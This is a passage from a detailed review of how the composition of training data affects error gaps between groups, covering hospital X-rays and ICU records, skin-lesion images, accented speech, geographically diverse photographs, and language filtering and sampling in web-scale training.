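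Hospital data could easily have the same structure. In Alloula and colleagues' X-rays, 35% of the images from portable scanners showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 11% of those from fixed scanners. If a developer balanced sex against disease, the model could still learn to treat a portable scan as a sign of illness. If doctors order portable scans more often for one sex, the errors would still differ by sex.

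On the celebrity photographs, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, but overall accuracy was 83.9%, so a gap of more than 16 points remained. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute correlated with blond hair explains the gap, because they ruled out other explanations, but they did not identify it. They also trained a model on the unbalanced photographs with a penalty for treating the sexes differently. Its error rates for women and men were almost identical, but its worst-group accuracy was only 14.6%, apparently because it failed to recognize most blond hair in either sex.

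### Checks before paying for new data

A developer can look for several of these causes using data they already have. The easiest check is to compare each group's errors at the threshold the product will use, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with their X-ray models.

The next step is to examine the labels. Ceccon and colleagues suggest summarising a dataset with three numbers: the difference between the groups' shares, how much better a model separates "yes" from "no" in one group than in the other, and how well the other features predict group membership. In their tests, each number changed mainly in response to the fault it was designed to detect, though the second barely changed in response to wrong labels in the reoffending data. There is no agreed level at which any of them is too high. A bad score on the second could reflect either wrong labels or a real difference between groups, so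 it is a reason to recheck a sample of labels by hand.

Someone planning to fine-tune an existing model can also measure latent separation, which requires a labelled sample from each group but no retraining. Small samples inflate the measured distance between groups, so it is useful to compare it with the distance between two random halves of the same data. Latent separation can help in choosing which attributes to balance first, but Alloula and colleagues do not think it can be used to set exact shares.

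A more direct check is whether accuracy changes with group share in the existing data. *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman, 2025) proposes two plots for this. The first, the representation association plot, has a line for each group showing how its accuracy changes with the groups' shares in a fixed-size experiment on the developer's own data. Every training set has the same proportion of ill people, so differences in how common the disease is do not affect the lines. Repeating the experiment with different samples shows how uncertain the lines are.

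Flat, overlapping lines mean that neither group is worse off and that shares make no difference. Flat lines with a space between them show a gap that changing the shares is unlikely to close. Sloping lines show that shares matter.

The second, the representation expansion plot, varies the size of the training set. It uses every combination of percentages of each group's data, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and shows accuracy for one group as a surface. If the surface rises in both directions, new data from either group helps that group. If it rises only with the group's own data, collecting more data from that group makes more sense. If it falls as the other group's data increases, separate models may be better.

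Vethman and colleagues tried both plots on Lifelines, a health study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands, with models that predict who will develop heart disease or diabetes several years later. For heart disease, accuracy for people over 50 rose until they made up about half of the training data and then levelled off. Accuracy for younger people fell only once older people made up more than about 60%, so a share of 50% to 60% for older people suits both groups. Changing the mix of sexes or education levels barely affected accuracy, so more balanced data would probably not close the gap between men and women. For diabetes, changing the mix by age, sex or education made little difference.

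The second plot led to different recommendations for different models. With a model based on decision trees, heart disease predictions for each age group improved mainly with data from that group. With logistic regression, a simpler method, data from younger people made predictions for older people worse, while data from older people improved predictions for younger people. Developers should therefore make the plot with the kind of model they intend to use.

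Both plots need a reasonable number of people from each group, so they are least useful for the groups most likely to be missing. Only 1.3% of people in Lifelines were migrants from outside the West, too few for Vethman and colleagues to plot ethnicity. A flat line also gives no information about people unlike those already in the data.

New data often comes from a different place, which can affect whether adding it helps. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one of 12 American hospitals and then added up to 1,000 from another. Neither the increase in a group's share, the number of its members added, nor a measure of how similar the two hospitals' patients were reliably predicted whether accuracy for that group would improve. The choice of hospital still mattered, since on average the best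 one raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

The improvement for minority groups was correlated with whether the new data brought the model's rate of "yes" predictions closer to the group's true rate. Part of this relationship is simple arithmetic. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 4%, at least 6% of its predictions for that group are wrong. Tan and colleagues' check also requires training on the new data first. A developer could buy a small labelled sample from each possible source, add it to the training set and test the model by group before paying for the rest.

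## Trials that add newly collected data

Researchers have also tried adding new object photographs, skin lesion images, speech recordings and hospital records to training sets. How much this helps depends heavily on how closely the new data resembles the test data.

### Photographs from six regions

Web scraping finds few pictures from Africa and much of Asia, so Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to take new ones for a dataset called *GeoDE*. It has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. More than 4,500 people took the pictures with an app from Appen, a data-collection company. Most of them lived in three or four countries per region. In the Americas, for example, they lived mainly in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

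The researchers wanted objects that look different from place to place, such as stoves, houses and religious buildings. They found candidates partly by training a model on older web photographs with one region left out, then checking which objects it recognised worse in that region. Each new photograph had to be well lit, with the object filling at least a quarter of the picture, and Appen's staff checked every one. Workers sent too few stoves until the researchers explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface counted. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

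To test GeoDE as training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues took a network that had already learned general visual features and trained only its last layer to name objects. They trained one version on 38,353 ImageNet pictures. For the other, they replaced 29,820 of those with the same number of GeoDE pictures. The table gives the percentage of GeoDE test pictures that each version labeled correctly.

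| Region | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7 | 86.7 | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3 | 86.5 | 19.2 |
| Americas | 68.6 | 89.1 | 20.5 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 88.2 | 18.8 |
| Europe | 69.9 | 90.0 | 20.1 |
| Average | 66.9 | 87.8 | 20.9 |

The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3, and every region improved. But most of the 20.9-point gain probably has little to do with geography. The gain on European pictures was 20.1 points, even though ImageNet comes mostly from North America and Western Europe and should already have covered European objects fairly well. The test pictures were collected with the same app and instructions as the new training pictures, so the model could also learn what GeoDE photographs look like.

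A better test uses photographs that somebody else collected. Dollar Street is a set of 38,479 pictures from homes in 63 countries, taken by professional and volunteer photographers and labelled with the household's income. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish GeoDE pictures from Dollar Street pictures, and it was right 96.1% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the different objects in the two sets, but the sets are not interchangeable, and a model can't do well on Dollar Street just by learning GeoDE's style.

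On the 13 kinds of object compared, adding GeoDE raised accuracy on Dollar Street from 60% to 69%. This is less than half the gain on GeoDE's own test pictures, but it is much better evidence that the new data would help on photographs from elsewhere. The 60% and 69% seem to count every picture equally, and counting each kind of object equally instead gives a gain of about seven points. Accuracy rose for ten of the 13, most for light fixtures (from 36% to 63%), and fell for dustbins, medicine and stoves. The fall for stoves is surprising, since GeoDE shows a much wider variety of them than ImageNet does.

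Even the nine points may not be entirely due to geography. People tend to post striking pictures online, whereas both GeoDE and Dollar Street show ordinary things in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues give these results by object, not by country or income, so it isn't clear which households benefited.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of place. They added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time and tested the model on that region and on Europe. Accuracy rose in both, as expected if the model was learning GeoDE's style, but it rose more in the region the pictures came from, and it was still rising when the pictures ran out.

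Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how many GeoDE pictures it takes to replace Dollar Street pictures, and vice versa. On Dollar Street's test, a model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures did as well as one trained on 3,000 from GeoDE. On GeoDE's test, a model trained on all 4,788 relevant Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. They take this as a sign that each GeoDE picture is more useful for training. The results also show how much a mismatch between training and test pictures can matter, since in both directions it took at least 12 pictures from the other dataset to replace one from the dataset being tested.

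### Skin lesions on darker skin

The best-known trial on medical images is Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues' *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). They assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of lesions biopsied at Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. Each lesion is labelled benign or malignant based on its biopsy, and skin tone is recorded on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The set has 208 pictures of types I and II and 207 of types V and VI, with the two groups matched as far as possible on diagnosis, age, sex and date.

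The researchers tested three existing models on DDI and then fine-tuned two of them on part of the dataset. They could not fine-tune the third, ModelDerm, because they could only access it online. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
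| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores for both dark and light skin and closed the gap between them. It took only about 400 training pictures, about 125 of them of dark skin.

The result is encouraging but is based on very few patients. The "after" figures are averages over 20 random splits of DDI, each of which kept a fifth of the pictures out of training for testing. Each test set contains only about ten cancers on dark skin, drawn from the same 48. The test pictures also come from the same clinics as the new training pictures, as in GeoDE's own test.

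The new pictures added more than a wider range of skin tones. The HAM 10000 model had learned only from dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, whereas DDI consists of ordinary clinical photographs, mostly from smartphones. The mix of diseases in DDI also differed by skin tone. Of the cancers, 42 of the 49 on light skin were common types, compared with only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (it scored 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), but the other two models still had gaps of 0.09 and 0.13. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped partly by showing the models rare cancers and a new kind of photograph. Fine-tuning another copy on only the light-skin pictures would help separate these explanations.

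Daneshjou and colleagues also used DeepDerm's original data to try three training methods designed to make a model work equally well across groups. None helped, and the AUC for dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. They conclude that the problem is the missing data. That is plausible, but they defined the groups by image source and whether the lesion was malignant, not by skin tone, so this was a fairly weak test of whether a different training method could fix the problem without new data.

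Collecting more photographs without biopsies could make matters worse by adding label bias if developers rely on dermatologists' visual judgements for the labels. When three dermatologists judged the DDI photographs by eye, their majority vote caught 84% of the cancers on light skin but only 40% of those on dark skin.

Later work has mostly measured the accuracy gap between skin tones again. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy still tended to be lower on darker skin, and that it fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested the general-purpose chatbot on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found it significantly less accurate at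 identifying melanoma in skin types III to VI than in types I and II. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a specialised dermatology model, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin, as judged by one dermatologist.

Collecting equal numbers of images of lighter and darker skin may not make diagnosis equally accurate for both. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2021 experiment with 150 images of each. The model trained on lighter skin was better at telling melanoma from another skin cancer. Other changes in the data can also matter more than skin tone. In a 2019 competition described in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best program's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8%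 on images chosen to reflect the variety of clinical practice. The program had particular trouble with diagnoses missing from its training data.

Suitable photographs remain scarce. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, a recent test of skin-diagnosis apps, still relied on 102 photographs from DDI, although *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites newer collections from sub-Saharan Africa and India.

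Some developers generate images instead. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) starts from a standard collection in which fewer than 8% of images show dark skin. It fine-tunes an image generator on those images and adds the output to the training set. The resulting classifier was right 92.14% of the time, but this overall figure doesn't show whether the accuracy gap between skin tones shrank. A generator can only recombine what it has learned, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that some synthetic skin images are unreliable for diagnosis.

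### More speakers or more accents

Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, varied the number of speakers, the duration of speech and the mix of accents in training data, one at a time. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on small amounts of speech from American, Mexican or Anhui speakers and tested it on other accents of the same language. For English, the test accents were those of people whose first language was Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese.

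The table shows the results of splitting a fixed amount of recording time among more people. The figures are character error rates, which work like word error rates but count characters.

| Language and total recording time | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 300 minutes | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 300 minutes | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 150 minutes | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

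More speakers helped in all three languages. The large improvement in Mandarin was in models trained on very little speech. With five hours of Mandarin, increasing the number of speakers lowered the error rate only from 23.1% to 21.3%.

Recording the same person for longer is a poor substitute for recording more people. Yong and colleagues trained English models on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American. The error rate on American speech kept falling, but on non-native accents it stayed at around 20%. Gwilliam and colleagues found the opposite for faces, where extra photographs of the same people usually helped more than photographs of new people. The tasks may explain the difference, since a face recogniser has to learn how one person's appearance varies between pictures, while a speech recogniser has to learn to ignore who is talking.

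Adding accents had little effect. In a set of 20 English speakers, the researchers replaced up to four of the Americans with one person each from Ireland, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Errors on the non-native accents fell slightly at first, then rose again. For Mandarin, extra accents didn't help. Yong and colleagues conclude that developers with little data should recruit more speakers before trying to add accents.

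That advice applies only to accents the developer cannot record. The experiment tested whether an Irish speaker helps a model understand Korean-accented English, and there is no obvious reason it would. It did not test the more usual reason for seeking a variety of accents, which is that a few Korean speakers might help.

### Finding African American English in voice searches

Google tried to make its speech recogniser work better for speakers of African American English by adding more of their speech to its training data. The recogniser had learned from short voice searches, few of which were in African American English. Only 5% of the human-transcribed searches came from southern states, and a dialect classifier labelled only 2% of those as African American English. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), by Garg, Huo and colleagues,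 describes how they found more speech in this variety.

1. They trained the classifier on about 43 hours of African American English, from YouTube and from the archive of interviews that Koenecke and colleagues had used in their audit, along with recordings of other American speech.
2. They ran it on untranscribed searches from southern states and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas, and kept those that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. This yielded about 8.4 million recordings, or 1.8% of the untranscribed collection.
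3. A larger speech recogniser transcribed them.
4. They fine-tuned the original recogniser on the result.

The table gives word error rates for African American English on searches from the South and for mainstream American English on searches from other regions. The last column is the difference as a percentage of the mainstream rate.

| Added recordings | Mainstream | African American | Relative gap |
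|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| South and cities | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Cities only (5.5 million) | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| South only (3 million) | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

Using both sources cut the relative gap in error rates from 25.0% to 15.4% without raising the error rate for mainstream speakers. Garg and colleagues emphasise that the southern recordings helped more than the more numerous city recordings, and they did for African American English (an error rate of 6.1% against 6.3%). But the southern set's gap was as small as 10.9% partly because the mainstream error rate rose from 5.2% to 5.5%. The combined set produced lower error rates for both groups than the southern set alone.

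The improvement was smaller for African American English in the large cities, where the error rate fell from 6.6% to 6.4%. More importantly, the same classifier chose the recordings for both training and testing. It found 94.7% of the African American English in one set of 100 recordings checked by people, but only 37.1% in another set of 200. Speakers whose dialect it misses are absent from both the training data and the test, so the test did not measure whether they benefited. Garg and colleagues recommend further tests on recordings that the classifier did not select.

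The new recordings had the advantage of matching the kind of speech in the test. Many recognisers, however, first learn general features of speech from large untranscribed collections, before any fine-tuning. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) found that this can perpetuate the gap when the speech in those collections differs from the speech in the test.

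### How much a gap moves by chance

An improvement of half a point could also be luck. A starting number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the same speech model six times on the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. They tested each version on Fair-Speech, the recordings they had used in their audit.

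The word error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six versions. The margin of error usually reported for a single version, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. The usual check during development, on held-out audiobook recordings, would have missed this variation because the six versions differed there by only 0.04 points. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

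Ginjala and colleagues define the normalised gap as the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. If the groups' error rates range from 8% to 13% and the overall rate is 10%, the normalised gap is 0.5. Their rule of thumb, based on their test of ethnicity, is that the normalised gaps of two models each trained once must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what the random seed alone could produce.

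The exact number comes from six runs of one model, so it should not be applied to other systems. The effect was also weaker with 960 hours of more varied recordings, although the threshold only fell to 0.28. For differences by sex and age, a change in the model's design mattered more than the seed. Google's recogniser learned from far more speech and may well vary less between runs. But Garg and colleagues give no range across repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 25.0% to 15.4% would recur. Many other results have the same weakness. Lin, Tsai and colleagues' *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) draws on more than 400 studies, and according to Ginjala and colleagues it does not discuss randomness in training.

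### Patients from other hospitals

A hospital that has used all its own records to train a model can add records from another hospital, which may help some patients and hurt others. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) explain why in *The Data Addition Dilemma*. More examples make the model's estimates less erratic, but if the new patients differ from the hospital's own, the training data as a whole becomes less representative of the people the model will serve.

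A calculation shows both effects. Suppose a hospital's true death rate is 6%, and it estimates that rate from the records of 100 patients. The estimate will typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points. The hospital then adds the records of 900 patients from another hospital, where 10% die. The combined estimate varies by less than one point from sample to sample, but it centres on 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.6%, which is 3.6 points too high. If the second hospital's death rate were 7%, the combined estimate would centre on 6.9%, only 0.9 points too high, and the extra records would typically make the estimate more accurate.

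Shen and colleagues put this in terms of the distance δ between the training data and the patients to be served. In the simplest case, with n₁ of the n training examples from the hospital itself and the rest from elsewhere,

δ(all training data) = (n₁/n) × δ(own data) + (1 − n₁/n) × δ(added data)

As n grows, the second term dominates. Real distances don't average this neatly, but the researchers prove that adding a sufficiently different source increases the distance for a broad class of measures. A larger distance raises an upper limit on the model's error, though the error itself may not rise.

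One study tested how adding data from another hospital affects models that predict which intensive care patients will die. It used records from the 12 largest of the 208 American hospitals in the eICU database, with 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. Adding hospital 443's records to the training data raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

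Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, as a way to choose between data sources. The more easily it did so, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, but differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not significantly predict performance. At hospital 199, a model trained on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

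The effects on individual groups were less predictable. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58% to 83%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%. These changes are probably mostly noise. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 patients were Black, or about seven in a test set of 400, and some groups were even smaller. In a group that size, a couple of patients could change accuracy by 25 points.

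Tan and colleagues studied groups more systematically, using the same 12 hospitals. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding 1,000 patients from the best, median or worst source, with and without calibrating the model afterwards. Calibration adjusts the model's predicted risks so that, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of death actually die.

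| Patients | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black, calibrated | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White, calibrated | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other, calibrated | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

A typical source made little difference. The best and worst columns exaggerate the differences between sources because Tan and colleagues picked the best and worst sources after seeing the results, and the highest of 12 noisy numbers will look good even if all the sources are equally useful. They conclude that choosing the right source matters more than calibration. But they compare the best source without calibration with the worst source with it, and a developer would not know in advance which source was best.

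They also write that combining the two generally improves the worst case, but the table supports this only for white patients. For the other two groups, calibration made the worst case worse. This may be because they calibrated each model on just 200 patients, few of whom belonged to a minority.

Accuracy could fall for one group even when it rose overall. At hospital 458, every source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly all lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At hospital 420, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell even when the extra records came from the same hospital. Those records came from the right population, so drift can't explain the fall, and chance probably plays a large part.

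Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the training data for urgent ones raised accuracy by 1.6 points for white patients and lowered it by 4.2 points for Black patients. The drop is weak evidence of harm, since 4.2 points is less than one person among the 17 Black patients in the 746 urgent admissions. Results for the larger groups are more reliable, and most of their changes in MIMIC-IV were under one point.

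### When the new data resembled the people served

The trials measure different things, but in several, results on test data that closely resembled the added data can be compared with results on less similar test data.

| Added data | Result when the match was close | Result when the match was poorer |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDE photographs | 20.9 points more accurate on GeoDE | 9 points more accurate on Dollar Street |
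| More hours from one American speaker | Errors on American speech kept falling | Errors on non-native accents stayed at about 20% |
| Southern voice searches | Error for African American English fell by 0.4 points in the South | It fell by 0.2 points in large cities |
| Three more hospitals, at hospital 199 | AUC rose by 0.013 | AUC fell by 0.016 |
| DDI skin photographs | AUC on dark skin rose by 0.20 to 0.24 | Not tested |

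The closer match gave the better result every time, but a close match depended on more than demographic group. For photographs it included how people held the camera, and for skin lesions it probably included the type of cancer. Among the hospitals, similar racial proportions did not predict which records would help. A developer who fills a quota for Black patients from whichever hospital is willing to share may therefore see little improvement in the model.

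The trials also differ in how much was missing from the original training data. Google's transcribed recordings contained hardly any southern African American English, and the skin models had been trained mostly on white patients, or on white and Asian ones. New data could therefore supply kinds of examples that these models had mostly lacked. The intensive care models had less to gain, since the same measurements probably predict death in much the same way at most hospitals. This fits the fixed-size experiments, where a group's error rose mainly when the group was nearly absent. The hospital researchers also had to add whatever patients another hospital had, whereas the others chose new examples to fill a known gap.

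Only GeoDE's designers tested their training set on pictures someone else had collected, and the benefit shrank by more than half. The DDI result could also shrink at a clinic with different cameras and patients. The test on Stanford's photographs is the relevant one for Stanford's own clinics, but a company selling a skin-cancer program to many hospitals would need to test it on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

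## Language shares and language filters in web-scale training

The most widely used image and language models learn from billions of web pages, far more than anyone could collect by quota. Developers still choose the sample, but through two software settings. A language filter determines which languages enter the training set, and sampling rates determine how often training draws from each one. Changing these settings costs little compared with paying people for new photographs or recordings, but it can only help groups whose data is already online.

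Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have little text online, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers (World Bank, *How well does AI speak your language?*, 2026). mC4, a collection of web text in about a hundred languages, had over 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria (Chung, Constant and colleagues, *UniMax*, 2023).

### Keeping only English captions

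Models such as CLIP use one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To name the object in a new picture, the model compares the picture's list with the lists for possible labels and picks the closest. CLIP and several of its successors were trained only on pictures with English captions.

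In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filter by training models on three versions of WebLI, a large collection of captioned web images. The first version had only English captions. The second had captions from around the world in their original languages, and the third had the same worldwide images with all captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, each on 10 billion image-caption pairs, to see how much results varied by chance. The table gives the percentage of images that the models labelled correctly.

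| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

All the differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. The largest difference is for landmarks, where an English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

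On Dollar Street, average accuracy rose by 1.4 points with translated worldwide data, and the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed by more. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest households but only 29.9% in those with less than $200 a month, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Some of this narrowing may reflect lower accuracy for richer homes, since accuracy fell on pictures from North America and Europe, but gains elsewhere outweighed those losses. The English filter accounts for only about a sixth of the original gap.

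Models trained on untranslated worldwide data did little better on Dollar Street and GeoDE than models trained on English-only data, partly because the labels in these tests are in English. Pouget and colleagues therefore also tested the image half of each model alone, by training a simple classifier to guess which country a GeoDE photograph came from, with at most 25 examples per country. The classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model, 37.1% with the worldwide model and 36.5% with the model trained on translated worldwide data. Training on worldwide pictures evidently helped the latter two models distinguish places much better, and translation mainly helped connect what they had learned with English labels.

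A developer who looked only at ImageNet results would conclude that the English filter improves the model. A multilingual test can also mislead. On Crossmodal-3600, a set of pictures with captions in 36 languages, Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions when the captions were in English or translated into English. They suspect that tourists took most of the dataset's pictures of non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

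### Worldwide data first, English afterwards

Pouget and colleagues also tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of data. They switched some models from one version to the other partway through training, and trained others on a mixture from the start. Because the worldwide set already includes the English pairs, mixing the two gives English more weight.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
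|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated worldwide data only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Mixture, five-sixths from the English set | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixture, half from the English set | 48.3 | 69.7 |

Finishing with English brought ImageNet accuracy back to the level of the English-only model and left landmark accuracy about two points higher, but it lost most of the 5.6 points that worldwide data had gained on landmarks. The half-and-half mixture kept 4.5 of those points and lost only 0.7 on ImageNet, which seems a better compromise for a product with users around the world. Differences of half a point on landmarks mean little, since results for identical training varied by about that much or more.

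The order of training matters because the last data used strongly influences the result. Fine-tuning for 50,000 steps was often enough to shift the balance, while training a new model on a mixture takes more than 12 times as much compute. Developers can therefore adapt a model trained on worldwide data for English benchmarks with little extra training. Adapting an English-only model to worldwide data works less well. Pouget and colleagues recommend that developers stop filtering for English in the first stage of training.

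### What translated captions add

Some developers unintentionally exclude languages other than English. About a third of the captions in a raw crawl of captioned pictures are in English. To remove junk, developers often score how well each caption matches its picture, using a model trained mostly on English. Captions in other languages tend to get lower scores, so most of the remaining captions are in English.

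Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, separated the language of the captions from the content of the pictures. They translated the captions of 128 million image-caption pairs into English before scoring the pairs, so that pictures from other countries would be at less of a disadvantage in selection. They then trained a model on each of several selections, using the same amount of training each time.

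| Training set | Pairs, in millions | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Selected in original languages | 25.6 | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Same pictures, captions translated afterwards | 25.6 | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Translated before selection | 25.6 | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Second and fourth sets together | 51.2 | 33.6% | 72.5% |

The third row is a control, in which translating the captions of pictures that had already passed the filter lowered accuracy. The gain in the fourth row must therefore come from the different pictures that translation let through. With translated data, accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for Africa, the region that benefited most.

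Worldwide data raised ImageNet accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment but lowered it in Pouget and colleagues'. The supply of English data probably explains the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only set was so small that the model saw each pair about eight times, and good pictures from elsewhere were more useful than further repetition. Pouget and colleagues had a far larger collection, where extra worldwide pictures replaced fresh English ones. Worldwide data still lowered accuracy when they applied their own quality filter, so filtering alone does not explain the difference.

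Captions in other languages do not help with information that people everywhere leave out. Someone captioning a photograph is more likely to write "a group of cats" than "six cats", and has little reason to mention what is absent. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 1.7% of captions in LAION, a very large web collection, actually involve counting, 0.2% the order of events, 0.1% position and 0.1% absence. On tests of these four skills, open-source models scored 54 points below people on average.

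Training on translated captions, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, did not improve the scores. Asking annotators for the missing details worked better. When instructions asked for fuller descriptions of the same pictures, annotators mentioned number and position two to three times as often, and fine-tuning on captions written for the purpose improved the models. Linguistic diversity can add unfamiliar objects and places to a training set, but developers who need a particular kind of description have to ask annotators for it.

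### Drawing rare languages more often

Developers of multilingual text models let many languages through the filter, so the sampling rates matter more. The usual method is temperature sampling. If a language makes up a proportion p of the collected text, its share of the training is

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the languages and T is a number called the temperature. At T = 1 every language keeps its original share, and as T grows the shares become more equal. According to Chung and colleagues, the developers of mBERT, an early multilingual model, used 1.43, while those of XLM-R and mT5 used 3.33.

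Suppose there are only two languages, with 99% and 1% of the text. At T = 1.43 the exponent is 0.70, and the smaller language's share is

0.01^0.70 / (0.01^0.70 + 0.99^0.70) ≈ 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.993) ≈ 4%

At T = 3.33, the same calculation gives 0.251 / (0.251 + 0.997), or about 20%. If the training run is as long as the whole collection, it uses each page in the smaller language 20 times and leaves out about a fifth of the text in the larger one.

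The formula has the same form as Rolf and colleagues' rule for minimising average error across equally hard groups, with T equal to one plus the rate at which new data reduces error. A temperature of 1.43 corresponds to a rate of 0.43, close to the values they measured, while 3.33 corresponds to 2.33, far above them. This suggests that sampling at 3.33 gives rare languages more weight than minimising average error alone would justify. The comparison is loose, though, because Rolf and colleagues assumed fresh examples and started from the number of people in each group. Temperature sampling starts from the amount of text, so a widely spoken language with few web pages still gets a small share. Chung and colleagues suggest exploring methods that give each speaker equal weight instead.

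Repetition is the main practical problem. With T = 3.33 and a training run of a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), text in the rarest languages in mC4 is repeated more than 100 times. A model trained on the same text so often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text in that language. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, this effect was obvious for Yoruba in the largest model, weak in the middle-sized one and absent in the smallest. Earlier researchers, who tested smaller models or shorter runs, could easily have missed it.

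Their alternative, UniMax, makes the shares as equal as possible without repeating any text more than N times:

1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
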